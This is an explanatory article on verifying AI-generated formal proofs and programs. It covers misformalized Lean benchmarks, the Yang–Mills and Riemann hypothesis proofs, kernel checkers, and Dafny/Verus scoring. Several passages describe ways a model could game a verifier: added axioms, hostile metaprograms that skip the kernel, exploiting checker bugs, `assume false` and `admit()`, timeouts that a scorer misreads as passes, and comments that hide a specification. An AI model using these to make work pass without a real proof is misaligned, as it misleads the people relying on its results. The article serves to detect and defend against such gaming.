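| FormalMath Lite, a subset | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244 to 488 each | 37 to 193 each | 0 to 13 each |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

All 199 added axioms are in ProverBench, DeepSeek's benchmark, and they appear to make up half of the certified defects. One states that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1. This is true, but a prover could cite the axiom instead of proving the inequality. Without the axioms, there are about two certified defects per hundred problems. The true rate of misformalization is probably much higher, because the programs can't detect a statement that is true but easier than the original.

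The miniF2F row shows 13 certified defects in an early Lean 4 version and none in Harmonic's corrected version. Many papers don't specify which version they used, which is a problem for anyone comparing provers.

### Lower and higher scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured the effect on scores by correcting 20 problems with certified defects by hand and running two provers on both versions. The faulty statements were unprovable, so neither prover solved any of them. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The sample is small, but correcting an unprovable statement cannot lower a prover's score.

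Statements that are too easy raise scores instead. ProofNet# repairs the weaker statements in the original ProofNet, and the provers that the team tested did worse on it than on the original. The two effects can cancel out. Suppose that 8 of 100 problems are unprovable, 8 are trivial, and a prover solves all the trivial ones and half of the other 84. Its score is 42 + 8 = 50%, the same as if it had solved half of 100 sound problems.

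A theorem with fewer hypotheses claims more, so it is usually harder to prove or even false, although *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists missing hypotheses among the errors that make a statement weaker. Omitting part of the conclusion makes a theorem easier to prove. For example, one ProofNet exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version omits the requirements that p be prime and divide 312, so a prover can choose p = 1 and offer the subgroup with one element, which is always normal.

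The paper's main example of a missing hypothesis is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the assumption that a vector space has finite dimension. The result holds in any dimension by the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard axioms include, although the paper says the assumption is needed. The Lean theorem is therefore true and more general than the exercise, so the omission is not really a defect of this kind. A strict reviewer might still call the Lean version unfaithful, but a prover gains nothing from the difference.

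### Open problems solved on a technicality

A misstated benchmark problem changes a score only slightly, but a proof of a misstated open problem can be mistaken for a discovery. Harmonic's prover Aristotle proved the formal version of Erdős Problem 124 without human help. That version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, which cites an account by Alexeev, nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The same work turned up a missing hypothesis in Problem 56 and the condition m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0 in Problem 480. The withdrawn solution to Green's Problem 24 involved a similar mistake, since its formal statement was only a known upper bound.

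A very short proof of a famous open problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement. Provers now help find such errors, but only in statements they manage to prove or refute.

In February 2026, as mathematicians were about to publish the solutions to a set of challenge problems for AI, Terence Tao wrote that Lean, used correctly, can provide extremely high confidence in a proof. But he warned that a Lean certificate generated by an AI system without supervision from a Lean expert might be unsatisfactory or even worthless. Besides added axioms and malicious metaprogramming, he named subtle errors in the statement that allow a proof "on a technicality", and said the risk was particularly high when AI had also written the statement.

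If a model misspells a variable or forgets to declare it, Lean's auto-implicit feature can add the unknown name as a new, arbitrary variable. The file then compiles without an error but states a different theorem from the one intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching this feature off in benchmark files.

Textbook notation can also mean something else in Lean. One Lean statement in their collection was supposed to express an indefinite integral, with the usual "+ C". In Lean, the integral sign there denotes a definite integral, which is a single number, and C is an arbitrary variable. The theorem therefore equates one fixed number with an expression whose value changes with C.

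### How well models detect unfaithful statements

Language models can compare a formal statement with the original text much faster than people can. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on 92 problems with known labels. They asked a model six separate questions about each problem, one for each type of error, which gave 552 answers.

| Model | Share of errors found | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of all answers that were correct |
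|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 87% | 30% | 68.1% |
| Gemini Flash, with reasoning | 85% | 30% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 91% | 24% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 88% | 20% | 39.1% |

The reported rates imply that the correct answer was "yes" in only about 82 of the 552 cases. A program that always answered "no" would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than any of the models, but it would have found no errors. The last column is therefore a poor measure of usefulness.

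The share of correct alarms is low, but some of the false alarms probably concern faulty statements. If a model noticed a real defect but assigned it to the wrong type, that counted as a false alarm for that type. A developer who only wants to know which statements to reread may therefore get better results than the table suggests.

Models were more accurate when they only had to judge whether warnings from the hazard-searching programs were real or harmless. The team labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench, of which 42 were real. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified 83.3% correctly, whereas calling every warning real would have been right 76% of the time. GPT-5.2 dismissed 7 of the 42 real warnings. The paper also reports that GPT-5.2 cut a larger set of ProverBench warnings from 427 to 277 without losing any known real defect, which is hard to reconcile with those 7 misses.

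Newer models have since surpassed those used in both tests, so current error rates are probably lower. At the measured rates, a developer with plenty of training problems could discard every flagged statement. About one error in ten would still get through, and training would reward any easy proofs those errors allowed.

### The Yang–Mills dispute

In the benchmark cases, someone can read the original problem and settle what the statement should have been. For other theorems, experts do not always agree on what the statement should be. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the framework physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a rigorous proof that the theory exists and has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only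 existence. According to the announcement, its models wrote an informal proof on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October.

OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they compared the Lean formalization with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They published about a million lines of Lean code but held back the 1,147-page informal proof, which they said they did not claim to fully understand.

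Peter Woit of Columbia University had already complained, in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), that the announcement did not explain what "existence" meant. Once the Lean code was public, he objected that the Millennium problem excludes this kind of result. The official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, rules out "weak existence" from a compactness argument unless other methods establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms of quantum field theory.

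A compactness argument shows that a limit exists without identifying it. For example, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sublist that approaches some number, but we can't tell which number from this fact alone. To construct Yang–Mills theory, mathematicians start with approximations on a grid of points and make the grid finer. If they rely only on compactness, the limit could be a different theory. A reader of Woit's post explained that it might be a free theory, in which particles don't interact, and said he knew of no standard list of checks for deciding whether a construction is Yang–Mills theory.

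The committee's experience supports part of this concern. In their 25 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that OpenAI's formal theorem was initially "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. They therefore formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

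These tests are the best available reply to Woit, because they establish properties of the limit. The statement doesn't directly address weak existence, but Jaffe, a committee member, helped write the exclusion and can hardly have overlooked it. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", though he thinks a proof of the mass gap is still far off. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit still maintained that the work does not solve half of the Millennium problem, and described the committee's assessments as mainly a check that the Lean code agrees with the informal claims.

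The two sides disagree about which properties a limit must have to count as Yang–Mills theory for the prize, which a kernel cannot check. Neither side's argument depends on an error in the Lean proof. Woit has a simpler objection to OpenAI's further claim of a "unified completion of the Standard Model", which is that the theory has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model.

A Lean proof can also state the right theorem but not match the paper published with it. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed a month later that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct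 proofs. If so, checking the Lean proof does not show that the written one is correct.

### What each remedy can detect

Patel (2025) asked in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* how to confirm that a finished proof matches the original problem file, and Lean users recommended SafeVerify and Comparator. Neither tool can find a mistake in the problem file itself.

Developers can look for such mistakes in several ways:

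| Remedy | Errors it can detect | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Try to prove the negation or find a counterexample | false statements, such as the one about M and N | true statements that are too weak |
| Try to derive `False` from the hypotheses | vacuous theorems, such as CombiBench's | statements with consistent hypotheses |
| Prove that two separately written versions are equivalent | a mistake in one version | a mistake in both |
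| Use definitions from an established library | faulty homemade definitions | correct definitions in the wrong place |
| Expert review | in principle, any difference from the intended meaning | whatever the reviewers overlook |

A program can try to refute a statement without consulting the original text, so it can check thousands of problems. A successful refutation makes the defect certain. The audit's programs tried only small values and simple tactics, so a statement they failed to refute may still be false or vacuous. A strong prover can search further, but no attempt at refutation would flag the group theory exercise, because its Lean version is true and has consistent hypotheses.

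A second version can catch errors that make a statement too weak. Suppose someone restates the exercise about M and N using integers, where subtraction works normally. An attempt to prove the two versions equivalent would fail, because one is true and the other false. It is better to write the two versions independently, preferably with different methods, since a model that mishandles 0 once may well do so again.

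Using library definitions leaves reviewers with fewer definitions to read. When ProofNet appeared, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set, a closed set in which every point is a limit of other points in the set. ProofNet defined its own, which ProofNet# later replaced with Mathlib's. The two definitions are interchangeable on paper, but in Lean someone has to prove them equivalent first. A library definition doesn't help an author who misunderstands it, as the indefinite integral shows.

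Human review can catch the widest range of defects, but the mechanical checks are still needed. People corrected miniF2F in detail for its second edition, yet the audit certified 8 defects in each of that edition's two versions. Mechanical checks don't replace human review either. The audit certified no defects in Harmonic's version of miniF2F, but one of the original problems defines a new operation on pairs of numbers and asks for its value at 2 and 6, while Harmonic's Lean statement is just 2⁶ + 6² = 100. Only a comparison with the original text reveals that most of the problem is missing.

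For a complicated definition, reviewers can also ask for proofs of facts that should follow if the definition is right. The Yang–Mills committee did this with its stronger tests. Choosing the tests still took knowledge of physics, but Lean could check the proofs, so the committee didn't have to judge a million lines of code by reading them.

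## Checking the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis already had a formal statement in Mathlib when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of it on 20 November 2026. With quantum Yang–Mills theory, by contrast, experts were still settling what the theorem should state after the proof existed. Alpöge had worked on the Riemann proof with Claude for about six weeks. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 20 months.

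Alpöge published a four-page note with the code instead of a conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, quoted at length in Mint (2026), certifying that the theorem was stated correctly and that its proof was correct. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the joint statement.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which has a finite value there. Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the standard estimate.

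### The checks and their results

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. menow.fr describes the log as it stood at 16:10 UTC on 22 November, and Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) and the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) add more details. The table combines these accounts with the joint statement.

| Check | Question | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|---|
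| Compilation | Does Lean accept every file? | yes, all 175,187 without errors |
| Comparison with the target statements | Do the theorems state what they should? | two independent tools found that they match |
| Axiom list | Does the proof assume anything extra? | no, only the three standard axioms |
| nanoda | Does a separately written kernel accept the full export? | yes, in about 27 min 42 s |
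| con-leche | Does a kernel with a correctness proof accept the full export? | yes, in about 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Does a second kernel with a correctness proof accept it? | yes, according to the joint statement |
| lean4lean | Does a kernel written in Lean accept every file? | yes, five of them after a rerun |
| Official kernel | Does it accept the full export when it replays it? | still running |

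Dozens of other people also compiled the library, according to unwire.hk. Lean's kernel normally checks each theorem during compilation, so a clean build rules out most honest mistakes. Repeating the build on other computers guards against a damaged download or a compromised machine. But every build runs the same software on the same files. If one file contained a metaprogram that let a theorem with an invalid proof skip the kernel's check, all the builds would still succeed.

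The axiom list rules out placeholders, added axioms and compiled evaluation. A kernel can therefore repeat every calculation in the proof, which is not true of the compiled version of Tomar's matrix proof.

lean4lean at first stopped on five files because checking them took more steps than its limit allowed. Sutherland raised the limit and ran them again. This gives the checker more time without relaxing any rule.

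Accounts differ on whether the official kernel had finished rechecking the proof. unwire.hk reports that it had replayed all 175,187 files, while *Гипотеза Римана* reports that the kernel's pass over the full export was still running on 22 November, along with an end-to-end check. Both may be right if the first describes a file-by-file replay and the second a single pass over everything. The unfinished pass matters less because the theorems had already gone through the official kernel during compilation, and nanoda and con-leche had accepted the same export.

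A slow replay isn't a sign of an error either, because a few awkward steps can greatly slow one kernel and hardly affect another. In the Lean Kernel Arena, the official kernel takes 14 seconds to check a small test called `proj-applied-struct`, while nano-lean takes about a thousandth of a second.

The reported times don't reliably show which checker is faster. con-leche checked the Riemann proof more than eight times as fast as nanoda, but in the Arena the two need about the same processor time for Mathlib (17 and 16 minutes). The difference on the Riemann proof probably has more to do with the number of processors or other settings in each run than with the checkers themselves.

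### Why the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. Their paper appeared 20 months before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording. With its conditions written as implications, Mathlib's definition is:

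```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. At 1, the function's sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so Mathlib has to assign the function an arbitrary value there, as it does for division by zero. The statement excludes 1 so that this value doesn't affect it.

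The definition could still be wrong if `riemannZeta` were not the zeta function. Its construction in Mathlib is complicated, but a reader doesn't have to follow it, because Mathlib also contains proofs that the function equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1, which the hypothesis excludes. No comparably short argument was available for Yang–Mills theory, where the experts couldn't agree on a list of properties that would settle the matter.

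Two comparison tools, working in the way Comparator does, confirmed that Alpöge had proved this statement and hadn't altered a definition behind it. Sutherland used one of them, a function of con-leche, to check five target theorems. Head Topics reports that he also tested whether the proof could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Such a derivation should have failed if the formal version had been too weak.

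The target theorems include a form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same kind of claim about Dirichlet L-functions. These put repeating coefficients in front of the terms of the zeta sum. With the coefficients 1, 0, −1, 0, for example, the sum becomes 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which helps mathematicians compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. The library covers every Dirichlet L-function, but there are other families of L-functions, and according to menow.fr, presenting the result as a solution to every version of the hypothesis would be excessive. Alpöge expects to extend the method to another version, the extended Riemann hypothesis, with more time.

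### Why the checkers read an export

Nobody could inspect 175,187 files for hostile metaprograms in a day. According to Mint, the communities therefore checked an export of the proof that contains only data, like the one Comparator uses. A metaprogram in the library could have changed what Lean printed during compilation, including the axiom list, but it could not do the same to nanoda, which doesn't run it. At most, it could have put a bad entry into the export that the checkers would then have to reject.

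The verdict also no longer depends on how the export was produced. If its entries prove the trusted statement from the permitted axioms, the proof is valid even if something went wrong during compilation. The remaining risk is that an entry triggers a bug in the checker, as in the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

### Checkers proved correct

con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust, are meant to remove this danger. Each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof. In outline, the theorem is:

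*For every export e, if the checker accepts e, then every theorem in e is true.*

A weaker version would show only that the theorems follow from Lean's rules and would leave open whether those rules are sound. Mint reports that the communities presented the two proofs as an answer to concerns about flaws in Lean's logic, which suggests the stronger version.

Tests can't provide this assurance, because they cover only the mistakes someone has thought of. The bug behind the Collatz proof was that the official kernel failed to check an expression supplied for a phantom parameter. Proving that kernel correct would have required showing that every type it accepts is free of type errors. The attempt would have failed for a type with a phantom parameter, exposing the bug. Carneiro took this approach in *Lean4Lean*, proving parts of his own checker correct.

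#### What the correctness proofs assume

Any such proof needs assumptions, including one about logic itself. Suppose that Lean could prove the theorem above using only its own logic, and that the checker accepted every valid Lean proof. `False` isn't true, so the checker would never accept a proof of it. There would then be no valid Lean proof of `False`, and Lean would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can do that.

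There are two ways around the obstacle. One is to assume more than Lean's logic provides. Carneiro had already shown on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory remains consistent with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals added, which are sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. A correctness proof could assume that these cardinals exist.

The other approach is to let the checker decline some valid proofs. Lean can prove that its logic is consistent when universe levels are capped at a fixed height, so a checker that declined anything higher could be proved correct within Lean. con-leche and con-ron each decline 6 of the Arena's 150 valid proofs. But at least two of the six appear, from their names, to test unusual numbering in the export file, so these results don't show which approach the developers took.

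A correctness proof doesn't guarantee that a checker accepts any valid proofs, since a program that rejected everything would also satisfy the theorem. In practice, both checkers accept all of Mathlib. Neither accepts any of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs, though each declines three.

The theorem also needs a formal description of what an export means, which can be wrong like any other specification. A kernel then has to check the correctness proof. The Lean Kernel Arena includes a 669 MB test named con-leche, which is presumably the checker's code and its proof. The official kernel accepts it in 3.6 minutes, and nanoda and lean4lean also accept it. con-leche itself accepts it too, but this is weak evidence because a faulty checker might approve a faulty proof about itself. For the other three to be wrong, the proof would have to trigger a bug in each of them, which is very unlikely to happen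 by accident.

Even if a theorem about a program's source code is correct, the compiled program still has to be trusted. For con-leche, this means trusting Lean's compiler and runtime, and one of the bugs fixed in September was in the runtime. For con-ron, it means trusting the Rust compiler and probably also a formal account of how Rust programs behave. The two programs' identical counts in the Arena suggest that they share a design, but running both is still useful because an error in one compiler would be unlikely to make both accept the same false proof.

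### Doubts about the result

James Maynard of Oxford put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 percent before the communities had certified it, according to a press report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* He added that one has to take care that a Lean verification proves the intended statement. The statement proved here matches Mathlib's older definition, which addresses that concern about as well as any check could.

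According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at once. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers this unlikely because a bug in one version of the kernel probably isn't in another. That is a little too optimistic as a general rule, since the false Collatz proof passed two kernels. But in this case a false proof would have had to get past nanoda, lean4lean and two checkers with correctness proofs, all within two days of its release.

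Even a proof this long could depend on a hidden exploit. If Claude had failed to prove one lemma and had exploited a bug in the checker to get it accepted, the other 17 million lines could all be genuine. Nobody has reported any sign of this. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

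Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof that he didn't fully understand, an objection the checks don't address. Conrad had supervised the doctoral thesis of Alessandro Masullo, who had spent almost 12 years on a different proof without using AI. Masullo released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages on the same day as Alpöge. Conrad considered the draft credible and without major gaps, while Masullo said it wasn't fit for submission. If Masullo completes it, mathematicians will have a second proof of the theorem that they can read from the start.

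Alpöge acknowledged in his note that his understanding is incomplete, writing that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". But releasing the code let others test the claim within a day, which they could not have done with the more than 250,000 pages he says his work with AI produced.

### Recognition and understanding

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. That listing follows from the institute's rules and isn't evidence of a fault in the proof. The institute considers an award only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept the result. Alpöge had not published a conventional paper by 22 November, so an award is impossible before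 late 2028.

General acceptance will probably depend on people being able to follow the argument. A kernel confirms that each step is valid, but it doesn't show which steps carry the main idea, which were detours, or whether the method would work on other problems. Alpöge gives a rough outline in the note, which thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for a related hypothesis about counting points on a curve instead of primes. Stepanov built a function that is zero many times over at every such point. The function's degree limits how many zeros it can have, which limits the number of points.

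Mathematicians normally take derivatives to tell how many times over a function is zero at a point, but whole numbers don't have derivatives. The new argument imitates these repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain, which is √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. For the primes below a million, the chain would have about a thousand links. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

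Such an outline is far from an explanation that a specialist could check. Researchers who studied OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result, found many familiar ideas in it. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who thought at first glance that the new proof was completely different. Alpöge expects others to simplify the new proof greatly, perhaps very soon, and plans to write a more readable version himself.

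Rubinstein has published a draft explanation of the methods. Readers who get stuck on a lemma in a written account could look for its formal version in the library and at least learn whether it is true. But the certification covers only the Lean code. A written proof and a Lean proof of the same theorem can differ, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release showed, so mathematicians will have to check any written version of Alpöge's argument separately.

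## Dafny and Verus: scoring programs with an SMT solver

Several kernels could recheck the Riemann proof because Lean had output it in full. Dafny and Verus normally don't output a complete proof, so a scorer has to rely on the result from an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. It also has to handle cases where the solver gives no answer.

### From a contract to a verdict

This Dafny method doubles a number by repeatedly adding 2:

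```
method Double(n: int) returns (r: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures r == 2 * n
{
  var i := 0;
  r := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant r == 2 * i
  {
    r := r + 2;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The precondition after `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures` form the method's contract. The loop can run any number of times, so Dafny can't check every possible run. It relies on the invariants, statements that must be true before the loop starts and after each pass. Once the loop ends, the only facts Dafny can use about `i` and `r` are that the invariants hold and that `i` is no longer less than `n`.

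Dafny derives a list of verification conditions, each of which claims that one set of facts implies another:

| Point in the program | What Dafny knows | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | n ≥ 0, i = 0, r = 0 | i ≤ n and r = 2i |
| During each pass | i ≤ n, r = 2i, i < n | i + 1 ≤ n and r + 2 = 2(i + 1) |
| After the loop | i ≥ n, i ≤ n, r = 2i | r = 2n |
| Termination | i < n | n − i is positive and gets smaller |

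Dafny then negates what has to follow, so that the solver Z3 can look for a counterexample. For the end of the loop, the query is roughly:

i ≥ n and i ≤ n and r = 2i and r ≠ 2n

The first two conditions force i = n, so r must be 2n, which contradicts the last condition. Z3 returns `unsat`, meaning no values satisfy the formula. It also returns `unsat` for the other verification conditions, so Dafny accepts the method.

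If the author leaves out the invariant `i <= n`, the query has a solution, such as n = 0, i = 1 and r = 2. The program never reaches these values, but Dafny can't rule them out and reports that it couldn't prove the postcondition. A model can therefore write a correct program and still fail because it didn't find the right invariant.

### Unknown answers and timeouts

Z3 can settle queries like these reliably because they contain only additions and comparisons. Most useful contracts also make claims about every element of a list. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search through a sorted list, where every entry before the returned position must be smaller than the target and every entry from there on must be at least as large. The solver has to choose which positions to try, and trying one can produce more to try. No procedure can settle all formulas of this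 kind, so the solver may run forever or return "unknown".

A scorer should count both outcomes as failures, because neither establishes that the program meets its contract. It should record them separately from ordinary errors, since the program may be correct. Dafny also lists timeouts separately in its summary:

```
Dafny program verifier finished with 3 verified, 0 errors, 1 time out
```

A scoring program that only looked for "0 errors" would record a pass.

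The verdict can also change even if the program's meaning stays the same. Renaming a variable, reordering definitions or changing the solver's random seed can alter the order of the solver's search and make it run out of time. *SkillForge* (2026), a system that generates verified Dafny programs, allows 30 seconds per verification call, so its verdicts can also depend on the computer's speed. Dafny and Verus can limit the solver's steps instead of its time, which makes results easier to reproduce.

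Software versions are another source of variation. *SkillForge* used Dafny 4.5.0 with Z3 4.12.2, while other recent experiments used Dafny 4.10 or 4.11. Small differences between published success rates may therefore be weak evidence of differences between the models.

Retrying a timeout with another seed is reasonable because a single correct `unsat` answer is enough. But every retry is also another chance for a faulty solver to return an incorrect `unsat`.

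### Constructs that let a program pass without proof

An author can also add facts that Dafny or Verus accepts without proof. If the body of `Double` began with `assume false;`, every later query would include a false statement. No values could satisfy such a query, so the solver would return `unsat` whatever the rest of the method did.

| Tool | Construct | What the tool takes on trust | Ordinary use |
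|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume P` | the statement P | finding out which missing fact blocks a proof |
| Dafny | `expect P` | P, although the compiled program checks it at run time | tests and data from outside |
| Dafny | a lemma marked `{:axiom}` | the lemma's conclusion | facts established outside Dafny |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | the body of a method or lemma | saving time while working on another part |
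| Dafny | `{:extern}` | the contract of code in another language | calling existing libraries |
| Verus | `assume(P)` | the statement P | finding out which missing fact blocks a proof |
| Verus | `admit()` | whatever remains to be proved | unfinished proofs |
| Verus | `external_body` | the contract of a function whose body Verus ignores | wrapping system calls and ordinary Rust code |

A benchmark with small, self-contained tasks can ban all these constructs in the part the model writes, but a complete ban would be impractical in a large project, which can hardly avoid external code.

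`dafny audit` lists a program's unproved assumptions, including `assume` statements, axioms, skipped verification and external code with a contract. It covers the whole program, whereas Rocq's `Print Assumptions` traces what a single theorem depends on. The command exits normally even when it finds assumptions, so a scorer has to read the report. Verus's `--no-cheating` option turns such shortcuts into errors.

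Dafny's verifier assumes that `expect` statements are true, although they look like tests. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 to write ten programs for each of 164 Python exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Their examples of correct behaviour were `expect` statements, so Dafny verified little more than termination and the absence of certain errors.

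Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a function or predicate in the specification. Another 3.4% had postconditions without such a reference, some of which may still have been meaningful. The original method's prompt had this form, so the model wasn't cheating. Most of the programs were good, but the reason to trust them was that 92.6% of all attempts passed the ordinary tests, not that Dafny accepted them.

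A contributor to the vericoding benchmark met a more extreme version of this problem with SPARK, a verifiable subset of Ada. According to *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, the contributor once mistakenly accepted a submission for which the prover had generated no checks, and the scoring program now fails any such submission. The program also runs deliberately bad submissions to confirm that it rejects them. Rejecting submissions with no checks wouldn't have caught most of the Dafny programs with no postcondition, since Dafny still had other conditions to check. A scorer can avoid the problem by supplying the contract itself and not letting the model change it.

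### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *A benchmark for vericoding*. Vericoding is their term for generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected specifications from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and library documentation, and used language models to translate many of them between Dafny, Verus and Lean. Of 12,504 specifications, 10,868 remained after compilation, formatting and quality checks.

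| Language | Specifications | Remaining after checks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The Lean percentages exclude 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications; the models together solved 41.8% of those. The paper's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% combine the results of nine models, so they overstate what a user could have expected from any one model. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

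One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The contract requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and its value to equal the sum of the two inputs. At least one model solved 48.4% of the tasks in this group in Dafny, 12.9% in Lean and 4.8% in Verus.

Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it verifies Rust code, where integers have a fixed size. In Dafny, the r in `Double` can grow without limit. A Verus version with 32-bit integers would need another precondition to ensure that 2n fits, and an invariant that lets the solver prove that r + 2 never overflows.

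#### How the benchmark detected cheating

The model fills in only marked gaps in a file, so it can't replace a postcondition with `true`. A validation script searches the model's text for known bypasses, such as `assume(false)` in Verus or `sorry` in Lean, and then the checker runs on the complete file. An attempt must pass both steps to succeed. Bursuc and colleagues also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in the next, which would hide the specification between them, but no model did this.

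They found some of the cheating strategies during their own experiments, but they don't say how many attempts the script rejected. To look for cheating the script had missed, they read five successful solutions for each language and source, about 120 in all, and found none. A sample of that size could easily miss a trick that occurred in 1% of successes.

The specifications were a bigger problem. Of the successful solutions that were read, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. The solutions met the specifications in the files, but those weren't always the intended ones. This makes the comparison between languages less reliable, because the same task can be easier in one language than in another.

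### The successors of 2026

Later work has improved on the low Lean result, at least on part of the benchmark. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. Under the original procedure, American closed models' results stayed roughly the same when the models didn't reason at length first. The models did much better when run as agents that could search Mathlib, and GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks with up to 50 model calls per task. Much of the difficulty in 2025 therefore seems to have come from the small number of attempts and the lack of search tools.

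DafnyBench is an older collection in which the program already exists and the model only adds invariants and other hints. It was nearly solved by 2025. The best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1, and the models in Bursuc and colleagues' test together solved about 96%.

*AlgoVeri* has harder tasks, which leave more room for improvement. It covers 77 textbook algorithms, such as operations on balanced trees, and experts matched the contracts by hand across Dafny, Verus and Lean. After a tool accepted a program, a language model judged whether the program implemented the requested algorithm. The numbers below are calculated from the published percentages. GPT-5.3 Codex had 8 rounds per task and Gemini 3 Flash had 15.

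| Tool | GPT-5.3 Codex: accepted | After the judge | Gemini 3 Flash: accepted | After the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 38 | 33 | 43 | 31 |
| Verus | 11 | 9 | 20 | 19 |
| Lean | 18 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

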